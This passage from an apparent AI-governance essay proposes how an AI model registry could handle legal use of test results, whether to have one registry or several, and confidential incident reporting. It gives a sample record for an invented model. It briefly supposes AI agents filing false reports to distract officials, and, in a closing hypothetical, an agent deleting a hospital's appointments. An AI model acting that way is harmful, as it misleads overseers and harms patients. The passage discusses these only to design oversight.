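Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation confidential while making companies disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. An AI registry could make a similar division:

- Basic facts, such as the developer's name, release dates and compute, get no protection, and anyone may use them in court.
- A claimant can't use the registry's copy of a test result, but can still ask a court to make the developer hand over the original.
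- Reports of actual harm get no protection from lawsuits, though a company that reports on time could face a smaller fine.

Under the second rule, filing a result creates no new legal risk, and the claimant loses nothing they would have had without the registry. The rule can't help if the developer never runs the test, so the law also has to require the important tests. Broader protection would be hard to justify on the aviation evidence, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a safety certificate.

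### One registry or several

A single registry with access tiers is simplest for developers, who file once and correct an address in one place. But one break-in could expose everything, and a mistake in the access settings could show test results to the public.

Separate registries joined by a shared identifier limit that damage. McKernon and colleagues describe how the FDA registers medical device manufacturers and their products, keeps a database of unique device identifiers, and collects reports of harm in another system. The drawback is that separate records become inconsistent. If four registries each have a 95% chance of holding a developer's current address, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 81%. It would be better to keep shared details in one index that the other registries read from.

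In American aviation, pilots gave NASA reports that they were reluctant to give the FAA, which is another reason for separation. But a shared identifier could destroy the confidentiality of such reports. If a near-miss report carries an AI model's number, anyone can look up the developer in the public index. Aviation groups would not recommend the NASA system to their members until the FAA agreed to leave airlines' names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. A confidential AI reporting system would also have to omit the identifier, and readers might still guess which of a dozen developers was involved.

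The best arrangement is probably a small public index, with the regulator's technical file and compulsory incident reports linked to it. Voluntary reports of near misses would go to an independent body and would not be linked to the index. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours combining compulsory and voluntary reports, for example by requiring them from developers and inviting them from users. Chan and colleagues warn that AI agents could write convincing false reports and distract officials from real incidents, so the independent body would need to check the reports it receives.

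### A sample record

Heron 3 and its developer, the Californian company Quillmere Labs, are invented. The model has 800 billion active parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula. Later training added 0.6 × 10^26, for a total of 3 × 10^26. The last column shows what a foreign government could see before any incident.

| Field | Full entry | Citizen | Buyer | Court | Regulator | Another state |
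|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0048217 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version history | 3.0, March 2027; 3.1, June 2027; 3.2, unreleased | Released versions | Released versions | All, on order | All | Released versions |
| Developer | Quillmere Labs, Inc. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners | Founder 38%; Teal Fund 31%; others below 5% each | No | If Quillmere agrees | On order | Yes | Under an agreement |
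| Legal contact | Agents in Sacramento, Dublin and Lisbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training and hosting | Trained at a site in Iowa; hosted there and at a site in Ireland | Countries | Countries | Sites, on order | Sites | Countries, and any sites on its territory |
| Compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | "Above 10^26" | "Above 10^26" | Figure, on order | Figure | "Above 10^26" |
| Capabilities and tests | Broke into 14 of 20 practice networks | Short summary | Summary and known limits | Quillmere's originals, on order | Full results | Short summary |
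| Security measures | Outside audit passed in May 2027; details held at Quillmere | No | Audit certificate | Details, on order | Certificate; details on inspection | No |
| Insurance | $200 million, to December 2028 | Whether cover exists | Amount and expiry date | Policy, on order | Yes | Whether cover exists |
| Incident contact | Staffed day and night | Public reporting form | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

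In May 2028, an agent running on Heron 3.1 breaks into a Portuguese hospital's booking system and deletes appointments. Quillmere's monitoring detects it, and the company immediately tells Portugal's registered contact the time, the system affected and what the agent did. Portugal can now also ask for the test results relevant to the break-in, but it doesn't need the exact compute figure.

A patient who missed an operation doesn't need a lawyer to find Quillmere's agent in Lisbon. If the patient sues, the court can order Quillmere to produce its original tests. A travel company that uses Heron 3.1 can check whether the regulator has suspended the model. The regulator, which already has the results from the 20 practice networks, can search its files for other models that performed equally well and ask their developers to check their logs.
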